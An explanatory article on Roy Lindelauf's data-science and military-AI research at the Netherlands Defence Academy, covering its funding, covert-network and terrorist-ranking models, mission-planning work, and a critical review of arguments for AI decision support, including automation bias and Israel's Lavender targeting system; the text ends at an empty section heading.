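# Roy Lindelauf and military AI research at the Netherlands Defence Academy

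## Who leads AI research at the Netherlands Defence Academy, and who pays for it?

Roy Lindelauf is professor of data science in military operations at the Netherlands Defence Academy (NLDA), which trains Dutch officers. He also heads the Dutch Ministry of Defence's data science unit, the Data Science Centre of Excellence, and holds a second chair at Tilburg University. With a few colleagues at the academy and the university, Lindelauf studies how armed forces can use artificial intelligence (AI) and what they must do to use it responsibly. He has also advised the global commission that grew out of REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), a series of international summits that began in The Hague in 2023.

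Data science uses statistics and computing to find patterns in data and make predictions. The group applies it mainly to decision support, meaning software that gives people analysis, predictions or options but leaves the decision to them. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In practice the difference can be small, as when an officer still makes the decision but has only a few seconds to accept or reject a target that software has proposed. Human control is therefore important, meaning that people must keep enough understanding of a system, and enough influence over it, to answer for what it does. Dutch defence policy calls for "meaningful" human control over autonomous and semi-autonomous systems.

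### The academy and the Centre

Officer training at the NLDA combines military training, personal development and an academic degree. The Faculty of Military Sciences is responsible for the degree, teaching the bachelor's and master's programmes and doing the related research. It came out of a merger of the academic programmes of the naval college, the military academy and the staff college.

The NLDA and the office of the ministry's chief information officer set up the Data Science Centre of Excellence. Its job is to strengthen the academy's research on data science and AI and to write courses for officers. The ministry also wants the Centre's researchers to advise the armed services' warfare centres when they revise doctrine, the written guidance on how forces fight. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) lists among the Centre's topics modelling social networks, detecting intrusions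 into computer networks, and predicting what state actors will do and where.

The Centre (DSCE), which does research and teaching, has its office in MindLabs, a building in Tilburg that it shares with university researchers and companies. The programme for its first conference lists staff including a lieutenant colonel as coordinator, an education coordinator, assistant professors and at least four doctoral students, one of them a major. Three of the staff were to lead a session on when data-driven models and dashboards improve decisions under time pressure and when they hinder them. Lindelauf was scheduled for the session on ethical AI. The speakers included two people who have helped put AI into use in the American military, Colonel Arnel David, director of the US Army's Task Force Maven, and Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general.

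### Lindelauf and the co-authors

Lindelauf flew Apache attack helicopters for the Royal Netherlands Air Force before turning to research. By 2006 he had two master's degrees from Delft University of Technology, in aerospace engineering and in applied mathematics. In 2011 he earned a doctorate at Tilburg with a thesis on the mathematics of covert networks. Universiteit Leiden's guest lecture announcement, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Military Purposes* (2023), confirms this outline. His military and mathematical background explains much of his later work, in which he tends to start from a military task and look for a mathematical model that fits it.

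*Roy Lindelauf*, a Tilburg University staff profile, gives 6 May 1996 as the start of his NLDA chair. That cannot be right, because he finished his master's degrees ten years after that date and his doctorate fifteen years after it. Probably his military service began on that date and a database attached it to his current post. He held the chair by December 2023, when Leiden announced the lecture under both his professorial titles.

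Four co-authors recur in the work on responsible use:

- Herwin Meerveld, the Centre's coordinator, is a serving officer with a master's degree in war studies. Tilburg University also lists Meerveld as a doctoral candidate, working on data science for strategic decisions.
- Lonneke Peperkamp works on military ethics at the NLDA.
- Marie Postma, who also publishes as Marie Šafář-Postma, became professor of computational cognitive science in August 2023, according to Tilburg University's *Dr. Marie Postma appointed Professor of Computational Cognitive Science* (2023). She studies how the limits of human attention and perception affect work with AI systems.
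- Eric Postma is a professor of artificial intelligence at Tilburg.

The group is partly military and civilian, but three of its five principal authors, including Lindelauf, hold posts in the defence organisation whose use of AI they write about.

### The money

Lindelauf's Tilburg post is an endowed chair, a professorship that an outside body sponsors. Such chairs are common at Dutch universities. Tilburg University's *Overview Endowed Chairs* lists his sponsor as the Stichting Wetenschappelijk Onderwijs en Onderzoek NLDA (SWOON), the academy's foundation for academic education and research. Other sponsors on the list include Rabobank, the chip-machine maker ASML and the national council for the judiciary. Academic Jobs' *Rate My Professor Roy Lindelauf*, a much weaker source, reports that the chair began on 1 June 2023 for a five-year term and that the Ministry of Defence subsidises it.

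The two accounts are consistent, given how SWOON was designed. Under Dutch law, an institution can award officers a degree that counts in civilian life only if a legal entity outside the state provides the teaching. Because the NLDA is part of the state, defence minister Hans Hillen proposed creating SWOON, a private foundation, to meet this requirement. His letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Defensie's *Oprichting Stichting Wetenschappelijk Onderwijs en Onderzoek NLDA* (2011), says the ministry would give the foundation about €20,000 a year and lend it the staff and buildings free of charge.

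Members of parliament asked what €20,000 could pay for. According to the answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2011), the lower house, it would cover travel costs, attendance fees and the foundation's legal obligations, while salaries stayed on the defence budget. SWOON had no buildings or reserves when it was founded, and its opening balance consisted of the first year's subsidy.

A sum of that size does not pay for a professor. Most likely, the ministry pays Lindelauf as an NLDA professor and SWOON formally sponsors the Tilburg chair, but Tilburg's list gives neither an amount nor terms. Hennis-Plasschaert (2015), a later defence minister, told parliament that SWOON had so far received subsidies only from Defence and that she now wanted the faculty to take on research with national and international grants as well. Some of the chair's money could therefore come from such grants, but nothing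 in the public record ties one to it. The ministry probably funds the chair through a foundation it created.

Hillen's design gave the foundation some autonomy, and its statutes guarantee academic independence. The academy's commander is the only serving official on its five-member board, which decides by simple majority. The faculty's dean advises the board but has no vote. An advisory council, preferably made up of university professors, monitors academic quality, and the ordinary Dutch-Flemish accreditation body assesses the degrees.

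The minister still has to approve new board members, the annual budget and any change to the statutes, and can order an inquiry into the foundation at any time. The Netherlands Court of Audit called this arrangement a hybrid that requires constant alertness about who has which role. Hillen replied that the design balanced those roles.

These rules protect the quality of a degree better than they protect a researcher who wants to publish something the ministry would dislike. The parliamentary papers contain no case of interference, and a military academy can be expected to have close ties to the military. But a group on the ministry's payroll that argues for more military AI is arguing for something its employer already wants. That is a reason to check whether the group's evidence would persuade someone with another employer, though not to dismiss its argument.

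Some of the work will be hard to check from outside. Tilburg University's 2024 vacancy *Postdoctoral position in Cybersecurity* describes a joint project with the Joint Sigint Cyber Unit, which the two Dutch intelligence services run together to intercept communications and gather intelligence through cyber operations. Lindelauf and Marie Postma were to lead the project, and the post was open only to Dutch citizens. The researcher would model the trade-off between the "societal risk" and the "operational utility" of cyber vulnerabilities, because a software flaw that an intelligence service can exploit also leaves other users of the software exposed.

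### The quarrel over military research at universities

In November 2026 the student union LSVb and the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel ("Stop Arms Trade") published a "black book" on the militarisation of Dutch higher education. The complaint in *Onderwijs en onderzoek voor oorlogsvoorbereiding. Waar is het vraagteken?* (Könning and Akkerman, 2026) is partly about war and partly about procedure. Seventeen academics, one of them from Tilburg, signed the foreword. They write that university boards and their umbrella body agree partnerships with the military without going through the elected councils, that the ethics committees meant to vet these partnerships are almost invisible, and that some colleagues do not dare to object publicly.

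The book's foreword and table of contents don't mention Lindelauf or the Centre. But the foreword mentions the NLDA's Faculty of Military Sciences, which became a network member of the umbrella body Universities of the Netherlands in March 2026. The first university case in the book is STEADFAST, a Tilburg project, under the heading "mini-drones for military decision-making".

Marie Postma leads that project, so the criticism does apply to the group through one of its authors. Tilburg University's *Large NWO grant for research into swarms of small drones* (2024) describes drones that fly autonomously or semi-autonomously under human supervision and collect information over crowded or hard-to-reach places. Soldiers could use them, and so could rescue workers after a natural disaster. The €2.7 million came from NWO, the civilian national research council. Postma argues for the project by saying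 that society should set the ethical and legal conditions for such technology, and that specialists in military ethics and law joined the consortium for this purpose.

On 1 July 2026, state secretary Derk Boswijk opened a defence innovation centre on the Delft campus and said it was time to "break down the walls" between Defence and scientists. *New military tech hub opens at TU Delft to explore military drones* (NL Times, 2026) reports that the defence ministry is relying on universities and industry to help it build a force around drones. That September, the universities' umbrella body signed a letter of intent to cooperate more closely with the ministry. The faculty said it joined the umbrella body's networks to gain access to knowledge and expertise. Hennis-Plasschaert had given much the same reason in 2015 for letting the faculty seek outside grants.

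The critics' procedural objection seems to be their strongest, and appealing to the Russian threat or to innovation does not answer it. For Lindelauf's group, it applies more to the work at Tilburg than to the work at the Defence Academy, which is openly military. At Tilburg, an endowed chair, a shared building and joint projects with an intelligence unit bring defence work into a civilian university whose students and staff may never have had a say in it.

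### Dutch policy and American software

In its Data Science and AI Strategy for 2023–2027, the ministry chose five areas for AI: unmanned autonomous systems, decision support and intelligence, logistics and maintenance, business operations, and safety. It wants the whole organisation to be data-driven by 2035. Most of the group's published work is on decision support. The Centre's wider role is to provide education and long-term research for all five areas.

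Since then the emphasis has moved towards drones. In its defence white paper of June 2026, the government set a target of achieving more than half of all operational effects with unmanned systems within five years, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Defensie zet onbemande systemen centraal*. NL Times' *Dutch military to expand drone warfare across all forces* (2026) adds that the plan closely links unmanned warfare and digitalisation.

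An unmanned system is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, since a person may steer it and choose every target. But when an enemy jams the radio link, a drone that can continue alone is far more useful than one that cannot, and people can control it only through limits they set before launch. A force that relies on drones will face this problem often, and research on decision support in a headquarters solves only part of it.

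The extent of Dutch progress in military AI is less certain than some of the publicity implies. On 29 November 2026 Lindelauf and Paul Verhagen, a technology analyst at HCSS, discussed AI and national vulnerability on *De Strateeg*, a programme on the radio station BNR. In a summary for *Strategische Vragen*, de Cuijper (2026) writes that, according to "experts", the Dutch armed forces are ahead in adopting AI and using it in operations. De Cuijper adds that Europe has the expertise for a larger role in military AI but still depends on American technology, and that digital infrastructure may be a bigger problem than weapons. De Cuijper does not attribute any of these claims to either guest by name, so they cannot be treated as Lindelauf's. Even if he did say that the Dutch are ahead, he would have been assessing an effort in which he runs a unit.

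The ministry is trying to reduce the dependence. The armed forces use software from the American company Palantir to process information and direct operations, and Boswijk expects to have a European alternative before the end of 2028. He warns that suppliers can so far replace only parts of the software and that joining those parts will take time (Monterie, 2026, *Nederlandse leger vervangt over twee jaar Palantir*). The Netherlands is also developing a cloud with Germany, which the German company SAP is building and which should be ready in early 2028, according to NPO Radio 1's *Defensie bouwt met Duitsland aan eigen cloud*. The ministry is working on a second cloud, cut off from the internet, in a data centre on its own land.

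## What has the research produced?

Terrorist networks are the oldest and most developed subject in Lindelauf's published work. The research closer to a soldier's daily tasks, such as planning a helicopter mission, is newer and consists mostly of proposals and reviews. Much of the work uses game theory, network analysis and optimisation rather than large AI models.

### Secrecy against communication

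The members of a covert group have to communicate to get anything done, but each link gives investigators a path from one member to the next. Lindelauf's doctoral thesis, *Design and analysis of covert networks, affiliations and projects* (2011), studies such networks. In *The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks* (2008), Lindelauf and the two thesis supervisors, Peter Borm and Herbert Hamers, asked which network shape best balances communication and secrecy.

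They score a network of n people and m links on two measures. The information measure, I, depends on distance, meaning the smallest number of links between two people. Add up the distances between all pairs, counting each pair in both directions, and call the total T. Then:

I = n(n − 1) / T

If everyone has a direct link to everyone else, every distance is 1 and I is also 1. I gets closer to 0 as messages have to pass through longer chains.

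The secrecy measure, S, is the share of the group that should stay hidden after investigators identify one member. It depends on how likely they are to identify each person, and on how many others that person then gives away. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) sets out two versions:

- **Equal exposure.** Investigators are equally likely to identify any member, and they then discover each of that person's direct contacts with probability p. This gives S = [n(n − 1) − 2pm] / n².
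- **Exposure through contacts.** Investigators identify a member who has d links with probability (d + 1) / (2m + n), and then find all of that person's contacts. This gives S = [2m(n − 2) + n(n − 1) − Σd²] / [n(2m + n)], where Σd² is the sum of everyone's squared number of links.

Equal exposure is a fair assumption at the start of an operation, according to the documentation of a *secrecy index* that implements these formulas in the programming language R. Later, people in central positions become easier to find.

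The combined score is the product, I × S, so a network that scores zero on either measure scores zero overall. The formula comes from the Nash bargaining solution, a rule in game theory for dividing gains between two parties, with information and secrecy replacing the parties.

Five people are enough to see how this works. In a star, four of them each have one link, to the fifth person in the centre. Four pairs are one link apart and six pairs are two links apart, so T is 32 and I is 20/32, or 0.625. With exposure through contacts, investigators identify the centre with probability 5/13 and then find the whole group. They identify each outer member with probability 2/13, and that person gives away only the centre, which leaves three of the five hidden. S is therefore 4 × 2/13 × 3/5, or about 0.37, and the combined score is 0.23. The same calculation for the other networks, with p = 1 in the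 equal-exposure columns, gives:

| Network | Links | I | S, equal exposure | Score | S, exposure through contacts | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star | 4 | 0.625 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Ring | 5 | 0.667 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Fully connected | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fully connected network scores zero because identifying one person exposes everybody. The star scores best when everyone is equally likely to be identified. When well-connected people are easier to identify, the ring scores higher than the star, and no other connected network of five people scores higher than the ring.

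The result also depends on p. Under equal exposure, all three networks score exactly 0.40 when p is 0.5, and the fully connected network is best at lower values of p. This fits the 2008 paper's general result that under equal exposure the best network is either a star or a fully connected one, depending on how likely investigators are to detect links. Exposure through contacts favours networks that look like cells.

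Investigators and the people they are looking for rarely know p. The choice of information measure, I, also affects which network is best. If I depends only on the greatest distance in the network, as the 2019 review reports, the best networks for 25 and 40 people look different.

In *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption*, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2011) examined how well the model describes real groups, using data on the Jemaah Islamiyah group behind the 2002 Bali bombing and on a heroin distribution network in New York. They concluded that covert networks are generally not "small worlds", meaning networks with short distances in which a person's contacts also tend to know each other. They also found that networks which balance secrecy and information are resilient to the removal of their best-connected members, a common counterterrorism tactic.

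The simulation in that chapter is weaker evidence than the two real cases. The three researchers generated 500,000 random networks of 100 people and kept the one with the highest score as an approximation of the best network. Random networks have little of the clustering that defines a small world, so the one they kept was very unlikely to be a small world. The search also left out sparse networks, because the researchers never set the probability of a link between two people below 0.3. A typical random network of 100 people would score about 0.43 on their measure at a probability of 0.2, compared with about 0.40 at 0.3.

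Evidence from other cells counts against the secrecy model. The 2019 review describes an analysis of the groups that attacked Madrid and five places in South-East Asia. Their networks became denser as the attacks approached and did not seem to reorganise much for secrecy. One explanation is that groups focus on the attack while they feel safe and change their structure only when they fear detection. If so, the model describes groups that fear detection better than it describes terrorist groups in general.

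### Ranking the members of a known network

An intelligence service that has mapped a network still has to decide whom to watch. The simplest measure of a person's importance is the number of links that person has. Another measure, betweenness, is the number of pairs of people who depend on that person to communicate.

Lindelauf (2009), in *De relevantie van sociale en complexe netwerktheorie in counter-terrorism en counter-insurgency*, shows that counting a person's links can rank people differently from counting the pairs who depend on that person to connect them. In a network of eleven people, one person has only two links but is the sole connection between two clusters of five, so 25 pairs depend on that person. Another person has four links, but no pair depends on them. Lindelauf warned that no "magic formula" identifies important people, and that accurate data on clandestine groups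 are scarce.

Neither measure uses what an analyst may know about the individuals, such as who has money or can build a bomb. Lindelauf, Hamers and Husslage (2013), in *Cooperative game theoretic centrality analysis of terrorist networks*, included such knowledge using cooperative game theory, the study of what players can achieve together. The analyst gives every possible subgroup, or coalition, a value for how effective it would be. The credit is then divided among the members using the Shapley value. If members join one at a time, a member's Shapley value is the average change in the coalition's value when that member joins, taken over all possible joining orders.

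*Ranking Terrorists in Networks* (Husslage, Borm and colleagues, 2014) presents a later version in which each person and each link has a weight. The value of a connected coalition is the sum of its members' weights, multiplied by the weight of its strongest link. A disconnected coalition is worth as much as its most valuable connected part, and a person alone is worth nothing.

Their example has five people, A to E, and six links. E has a weight of 4 because of a part in an earlier attack and access to money, and everyone else has 1. A and B communicate often, so their link has a weight of 3 and the others 1. The scores are:

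- B: 6.42
- A: 6.17
- D: 5.58
- E: 4.08
- C: 1.75

C has three links, as many as B and D, but ranks last because the others can mostly reach each other without it. D ranks high because only D connects E to the rest.

Husslage and colleagues then ranked the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001. They took the links from a map Valdis Krebs had drawn from public sources, and the weights from the 9/11 Commission's report. The top five were Mohamed Atta, Ziad Jarrah, Marwan al-Shehhi, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Hani Hanjour. Four of these five piloted the hijacked planes, so the result looks impressive.

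Part of that success comes from the inputs. Atta and Jarrah had the highest weight, 4, and al-Shehhi had 3, all based on what an official inquiry learned after the attack. Hanjour is better evidence for the method because he had the minimum weight, 1, and reached the top five through his position in the network.

The researchers also tested how much errors in the data would change the top five. When they added or removed up to four of the 33 links at random, the top five stayed the same in half of 1,000 simulations, and in another quarter one person dropped out. Changing the weights of four random people usually replaced one member of the top five. The ranking was more sensitive to the weight of a single link. When they raised the link between the two lowest-ranked hijackers from 1 to 4, both entered the top five, and the new ranking differed more from the original than an average random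 ranking did. An analyst who overrates one phone call could therefore send surveillance to the wrong people.

The Shapley value is also hard to compute. Michalak, Rahwan and colleagues, who were not part of Lindelauf's team, proved in *Computational Analysis of Connectivity Games* (2013) that an efficient exact method for all networks of this type is unlikely to exist. Their exact algorithm ranked the 36 people in a 9/11 network in 38 minutes, while a general one would have needed weeks.

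van Campen, Hamers and colleagues (2016), in *A New Approximation Method for the Shapley Value*, with Lindelauf among them, estimated the values from a sample of joining orders instead. They arranged the sample so that each person appears equally often in each position. On 50 randomly generated games of 100 players, with 5,000 orders, the average error fell from 16% with ordinary random sampling to 11%. This let them rank all 69 hijackers and accomplices on Krebs's larger map, which has about 1.7 × 10⁹⁸ possible orders. A sample of 10,000 orders took five minutes, and a sample fifty times larger gave the same ten names at the top.

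This time van Campen and colleagues analysed a larger network and used only its structure, without personal weights. Atta still came first, but Essid Sami Ben Khemais, a former head of operations for al-Qaeda in Italy, came second. Al-Shehhi fell from third to thirteenth, and Jarrah fell from second to outside the top fifteen. A ranking that is stable against small errors can therefore still change substantially when an analyst draws the boundary of the network differently or uses other information.

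The Bali study shows how much the results depend on the analyst's formula. According to Michalak and colleagues, Lindelauf's team defined a coalition's value as its number of links divided by their total weight, where weight represents how often people communicate. Frequent communication therefore lowers a coalition's value in this study but raises it in the five-person example. Both choices are reasonable, since frequent contact can mean close cooperation or a greater risk of detection. Husslage and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage because an analyst can fit the formula to the threat, but an analyst can also adjust the formula until the ranking looks right.

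Some people whom standard measures had placed low came near the top of the Bali ranking. Azahari bin Husin, the bomb expert whom investigators considered the brain behind the operation, was in the top five, and Feri, a suicide bomber, came third. But there is no independent list of who mattered most to check the ranking against, and a group might replace a bomber more easily than an organiser.

The personal data raise a similar problem. *Math helps to find terrorists*, an article in Tilburg University's newspaper Univers, reports that the team used attendance at meetings and training camps, and judged radicalisation partly from suicide testaments. A service may not have such testaments until after an attack.

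*Centraliteitsanalyses van terroristische netwerken* (Hamers, Husslage and Lindelauf, 2011), a report for the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, presented the Bali and 9/11 cases to a policy audience. *Analysing ISIS Zerkani Network using the Shapley Value* (Hamers, Lindelauf and Husslage, 2019) ranked the members of the network behind the Paris attack of November 2015 and the Brussels attack of March 2016. *Efficiently computing the Shapley value of connectivity games in low-treewidth graphs* (van der Zanden, Bodlaender and Hamers, 2023) computed exact Shapley values for several covert networks, where earlier work could only approximate them. The algorithm is fast when a network's structure is close to a tree.

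All three attack studies use real data, but from networks that investigators reconstructed after the attacks. An intelligence service trying to detect a planned attack has network data that omits some plotters and includes many innocent acquaintances. The studies don't measure how often the ranking would point to the wrong people in that situation.

### Planning a helicopter mission

The helicopter work is at an earlier stage. It appeared in *Towards a Data-Driven Military* (Pijpers, Voskuijl and Beeres, 2023), a volume from the NLDA's Faculty of Military Sciences. Lindelauf, a former Apache pilot, wrote a chapter there with his colleagues Herman Monsuur and Mark Voskuijl on whether algorithms can help crews plan missions.

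A plan has to consider several things together: the route, the helicopter's configuration, the opponent's likely behaviour, and who flies in which aircraft. These factors affect each other. For example, a heavier load limits how a helicopter can manoeuvre. The chapter therefore proposes multi-level optimisation, which breaks a large planning problem into linked smaller ones.

One of these is trajectory optimisation, which uses a mathematical model of the helicopter to calculate the best path through a manoeuvre. A planner has to choose what "best" means, such as the fastest path or the one least exposed to enemy fire. The chapter models the opponent using search games, in which one side looks for another that is trying to avoid it. Lindelauf had previously co-authored *The "Princess and Monster" Game on an Interval* (2008), which studies such a game.

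The chapter contains a proposed planning process and surveys of the numerical methods, helicopter models and earlier studies that could go into it. None of its figures or tables reports a trial with crews or a comparison with human-made plans. Lindelauf later co-wrote *Dealing with Multiple Optimization Objectives for UAV Path Planning in Hostile Environments* (2024), a literature review on choosing a drone's route to meet several aims.

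### Rules that predict attacks

In a 2022 article on prediction published by Defensie, the Dutch defence ministry, Lindelauf describes an imaginary country where NATO has a mission and several terrorist groups are active. A system has collected data on 770 social, political and economic variables over ten years, and an algorithm turns the data into rules for predicting when a group will attack. Under one rule, an attack is very likely if the group receives money from abroad and its enemies have killed no more than four of its leaders. Under another, an attack within three months is unlikely if the group has internal divisions.

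An expert then turns the rules into policy. The mission sends patrols where the system predicts attacks and makes a deepfake video of the group's leaders to create divisions. Meanwhile, other software screens ships and gives "suspicious scores" to a network of 70,000 people and businesses at a port. It lists a hundred potential suspects, and special forces make arrests and find explosives.

The article calls the scenario fictitious, names no study behind the 770 variables, and gives no accuracy for the rules. Lindelauf does say that all the models already exist in academia, which is plausible for the rule learning. The 2019 review describes a system called SOMA (Stochastic Opponent Modeling Agent), which researchers applied to violent political groups. It searches data on past behaviour for conditions, such as foreign financial support, under which a group becomes more likely to carry out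 kidnappings or attacks abroad. According to the review, this helps because there are so many combinations of conditions and actions that a human analyst could easily miss an interesting one.

With so many combinations, some rules will also fit the past by chance. Ten years contain only 120 months, so monthly data would give the scenario more than six variables for every observation. The rules therefore need testing on later events that were not used to find them.

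A rule that links divisions to fewer attacks does not show that creating divisions with a deepfake would prevent an attack. Something else, such as a military defeat, might cause both. And if ten of the 70,000 people and businesses at the port were involved in a plot, at least 90 of the hundred suspects flagged by the software would be innocent. Lindelauf does not present the scenario as ready for use. In the article he asks whether anyone can use such tools "without any caveats", and points to research on building privacy and transparency into algorithms.

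Some of Lindelauf's other work on forecasting and pattern analysis concerns real events. *Understanding the timing of Chinese border incursions into India* (2021) and *Rising tension in the Himalayas* (2022) analyse when and where Chinese forces crossed a disputed border. *A Drone Early Warning System for Predicting Threatening Trajectories* (2025) applies prediction to drone paths, which fits the ministry's growing interest in unmanned systems.

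### Information overload, privacy and the state of the field

In the same volume as the helicopter chapter, Tess Horlings, Lindelauf and Sebastiaan Rietjens study information overload in military intelligence and security organisations. They describe the relationship between information and decision quality as an upside-down U, in which more information improves decisions until people can no longer process it all, and then makes them worse. On this view, a tool that sends an analyst another hundred alerts a day could do harm even if most are correct.

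In another chapter, Job Timmermans and Lindelauf treat privacy and algorithmic performance as two values and plot technical solutions against both. A solution might, for example, protect privacy well but predict poorly. An organisation can set a minimum for each value and reject any solution that falls below either. They call this a "conceptual investigation". The plots help people state what they are giving up, but plotting a real system would require a way to measure privacy and an agreement on how much is enough.

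Lindelauf and Herwin Meerveld, the Centre's coordinator, also reviewed the wider field in *Data Science in Military Decision-Making* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2024), identifying where research has concentrated and where it has left gaps. They circulated a first version as a working paper in 2022, and the journal accepted the article in May 2024. Any gap they identified may have narrowed since then, because AI has advanced quickly.

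## Can it be irresponsible not to use AI in the military?

Arguments about the ethics of military AI usually concern the harm that using it could do. In *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* (2023), Meerveld, Lindelauf, Eric Postma and Marie Postma argue that failing to use it can also do harm. Their short paper makes a good case for finding out whether AI would help with a given military task, but a weaker one for putting AI into use, because it describes possible benefits and contains no measured results from operations.

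### Four quadrants

The paper divides the debate into four quadrants, depending on whether people are discussing humans or machines, and strengths or weaknesses:

- **Human strength:** people outperform machines at highly complex tasks.
- **Human weakness:** people are prone to bias and can process only so much information in the time they have.
- **Machine strength:** computers can search large amounts of data, run many simulations and expand their memory.
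- **Machine weakness:** AI systems can inherit bias from their data, make technical errors or act in unforeseen ways if they have too much autonomy.

Meerveld and colleagues say that most of the literature focuses on the machine weakness quadrant and on the end of the process, when a weapon engages a target. They want the debate to cover all four quadrants and every step leading up to an attack. They rely partly on the group's own literature review, which found that most studies of these topics came from the social sciences.

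This complaint was fairer in 2023 than it is now. Assaad and Dorsey's *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025) examines decision support as well as autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks in Geneva under a UN resolution, also goes beyond the organisation's earlier research on autonomous weapons. Critics have widened the debate much as the four researchers wanted, but many are more worried about decision support than the researchers were.

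### AI in the seven planning steps

The military decision-making process (MDMP) is a planning method that takes a staff from receiving a mission to issuing orders. The paper uses the US Army's seven-step version. A "course of action" is one possible plan. The paper ties only some of its examples to a step, so the table places the others according to what the software would do.

| Step | What happens | The paper's examples of AI |
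| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Receipt of mission | The staff receives the task and gathers what it needs | Summarising long texts |
| 2. Mission analysis | The staff studies the task, the terrain and the enemy | Analysing terrain, recognising objects in satellite images, predicting enemy troop locations |
| 3. Course of action development | The staff drafts several plans | Adapting software that routes ships around bad weather or picks sports teams |
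| 4. Course of action analysis | The staff plays each plan against the enemy's likely response | Wargames that help players understand how an adversary thinks, 3D views of a plan |
| 5. Course of action comparison | The staff compares the plans | None specific to this step |
| 6. Course of action approval | The commander chooses | Sensors that detect when a decision-maker is overloaded or distracted |
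| 7. Orders | The staff writes and distributes the orders | None specific to this step |

Most of the examples belong to steps 2 to 4, where the staff collects information and drafts options. The paper offers little on comparing and approving plans, which involves deciding how much risk to accept and who should bear it. It nevertheless says that "each step in this process lends itself to automation". This probably means parts of each step, since the paper also accepts that AI cannot fully replace human decision-making.

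Other examples come from targeting, a related process with its own cycle. AI could speed up target system analysis, the search for the most vulnerable parts of an enemy's organisation, which normally takes months. Automated tools already help staff choose a weapon for a target and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. A person may still make the final decision in all these cases, but by then software has influenced which targets that person sees and how dangerous an attack looks, so a debate about AI's role before an attack is still a debate about killing.

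### The argument and its concessions

The argument has three premises:

1. People who plan military operations are biased and short of time.
2. AI can relieve both limits.
3. Ignoring this help may increase the risk to soldiers and civilians.

Meerveld and colleagues conclude that ignoring it would be "irresponsible and unethical".

They describe their approach as consequentialist, meaning they judge the use of AI by its results. They want those results to include military effectiveness as well as the risks of AI. This is reasonable, since an army that plans badly can get its own soldiers and many civilians killed. But effectiveness has no moral value of its own. A more effective army does more harm if it is fighting an unjust war. A consequentialist also has to count civilians on the enemy's side, and the paper contains no method for weighing a soldier's safety against a civilian's.

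The authors concede that every machine learning system needs built-in assumptions to make predictions about new data, and that a system that learns from past human decisions can learn the biases in them. They hope that uncovering these biases will also reveal how people went wrong in the past. They also think commanders need to know how a system works, what it bases its output on and which tasks suit it.

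The four researchers do not defend autonomous weapons. They write that people generally consider such weapons illegal and immoral, even though the weapons might reduce the risk to soldiers. Their claim overstates agreement about the law. No treaty banned autonomous weapons as a class in 2023, and American policy allowed their development subject to review. The researchers do allow for some military robots that act in self-defence under human control.

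### Does decision support reduce error?

The first premise is plausible. Planners work under pressure with incomplete information, and psychologists have documented many biases that affect people in such conditions. One of the paper's examples is anchoring, in which people rely too heavily on the first information they receive. Helicopter crews who start with a list of good battle positions may fail to look for better ones.

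The shortage of time is harder to solve than the paper implies. One reason the paper gives for automation is the need to observe, decide and act faster than the opponent. If both sides adopt similar software, both will act faster, and perhaps neither will have more time to think.

The second premise needs better evidence. The paper states that automated analysis of competing hypotheses can avoid confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In this technique, an analyst lists several explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. The paper cites Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), who randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not and found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias. The technique may also have made the analysts' judgements less consistent. An automated version might do better, but they did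 not test one.

Decision support can also introduce automation bias, which is undue trust in a machine's output. The paper covers bias in people and in machines but does not discuss this bias, which arises when people use machines. If software produced the first list of battle positions in the paper's helicopter example, the crew could anchor on that list just as easily, and might trust it more because a computer made it.

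*Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) that compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. People with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them and followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. People without the aid monitored better. The experiment shows that a good aid can make people worse at noticing its failures, but it does not show how often trained officers defer to current military software.

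Much of the recent evidence concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military uses to find suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. The international lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explain how it works in an interview, *Automatisierte Todeslisten* (Kurz, 2026). The system combines data such as phone locations, payments, drone footage and family relationships. It then scores each person in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resemble known cases. Someone sets a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a target.

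*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) puts Lavender's margin of error in identifying people at 10% and says operators can defer to the system. The Israeli military says analysts verify whether targets meet the criteria in international law and its own directives. According to media investigations, Lavender has marked tens of thousands of people. If one in ten people on a list of 30,000 did not belong there, the list would expose 3,000 people to attack by mistake.

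The 10% figure comes with no comparable rate for manual work, so it does not prove that Lavender made more errors than analysts would have made without it. But even software that is more accurate than people can increase the number of mistakes if it proposes many more targets. Suppose analysts working alone propose 100 targets and are wrong about 20% of them. If software proposes 1,000 targets and is wrong about 10%, the number of mistaken targets rises from 20 to 100.

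The effect of AI also depends on what an armed force does with the labour it saves. Officers could spend the time checking each target more carefully. But the defence expert Bart van den Berg says in NPO Radio 1's *AI speelt steeds grotere rol in oorlogen* that 20 people now do target selection that used to take 2,000, and he doubts the quality of the resulting lists. If staff numbers fall that far, each remaining person has many more AI suggestions to check.

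Van den Berg also thinks an AI error could well explain a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran that killed dozens of people in spring 2026, but this is speculation. As the case illustrates, the third premise is hard to test because outsiders can see the damage from an attack but usually can't see whether software contributed to it, or how many attacks better software prevented.

Assaad and Dorsey still question proponents' claims that AI reduces human error and civilian harm. Talk of precision is no substitute for evidence either. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) lists "surgical strikes" and "precision targeting" among the terms that make the violence of war seem normal. Evidence from operations does not yet show that decision support reduces error overall, and Lavender gives good reason to doubt that it does in targeting.

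### Objections to AI in targeting

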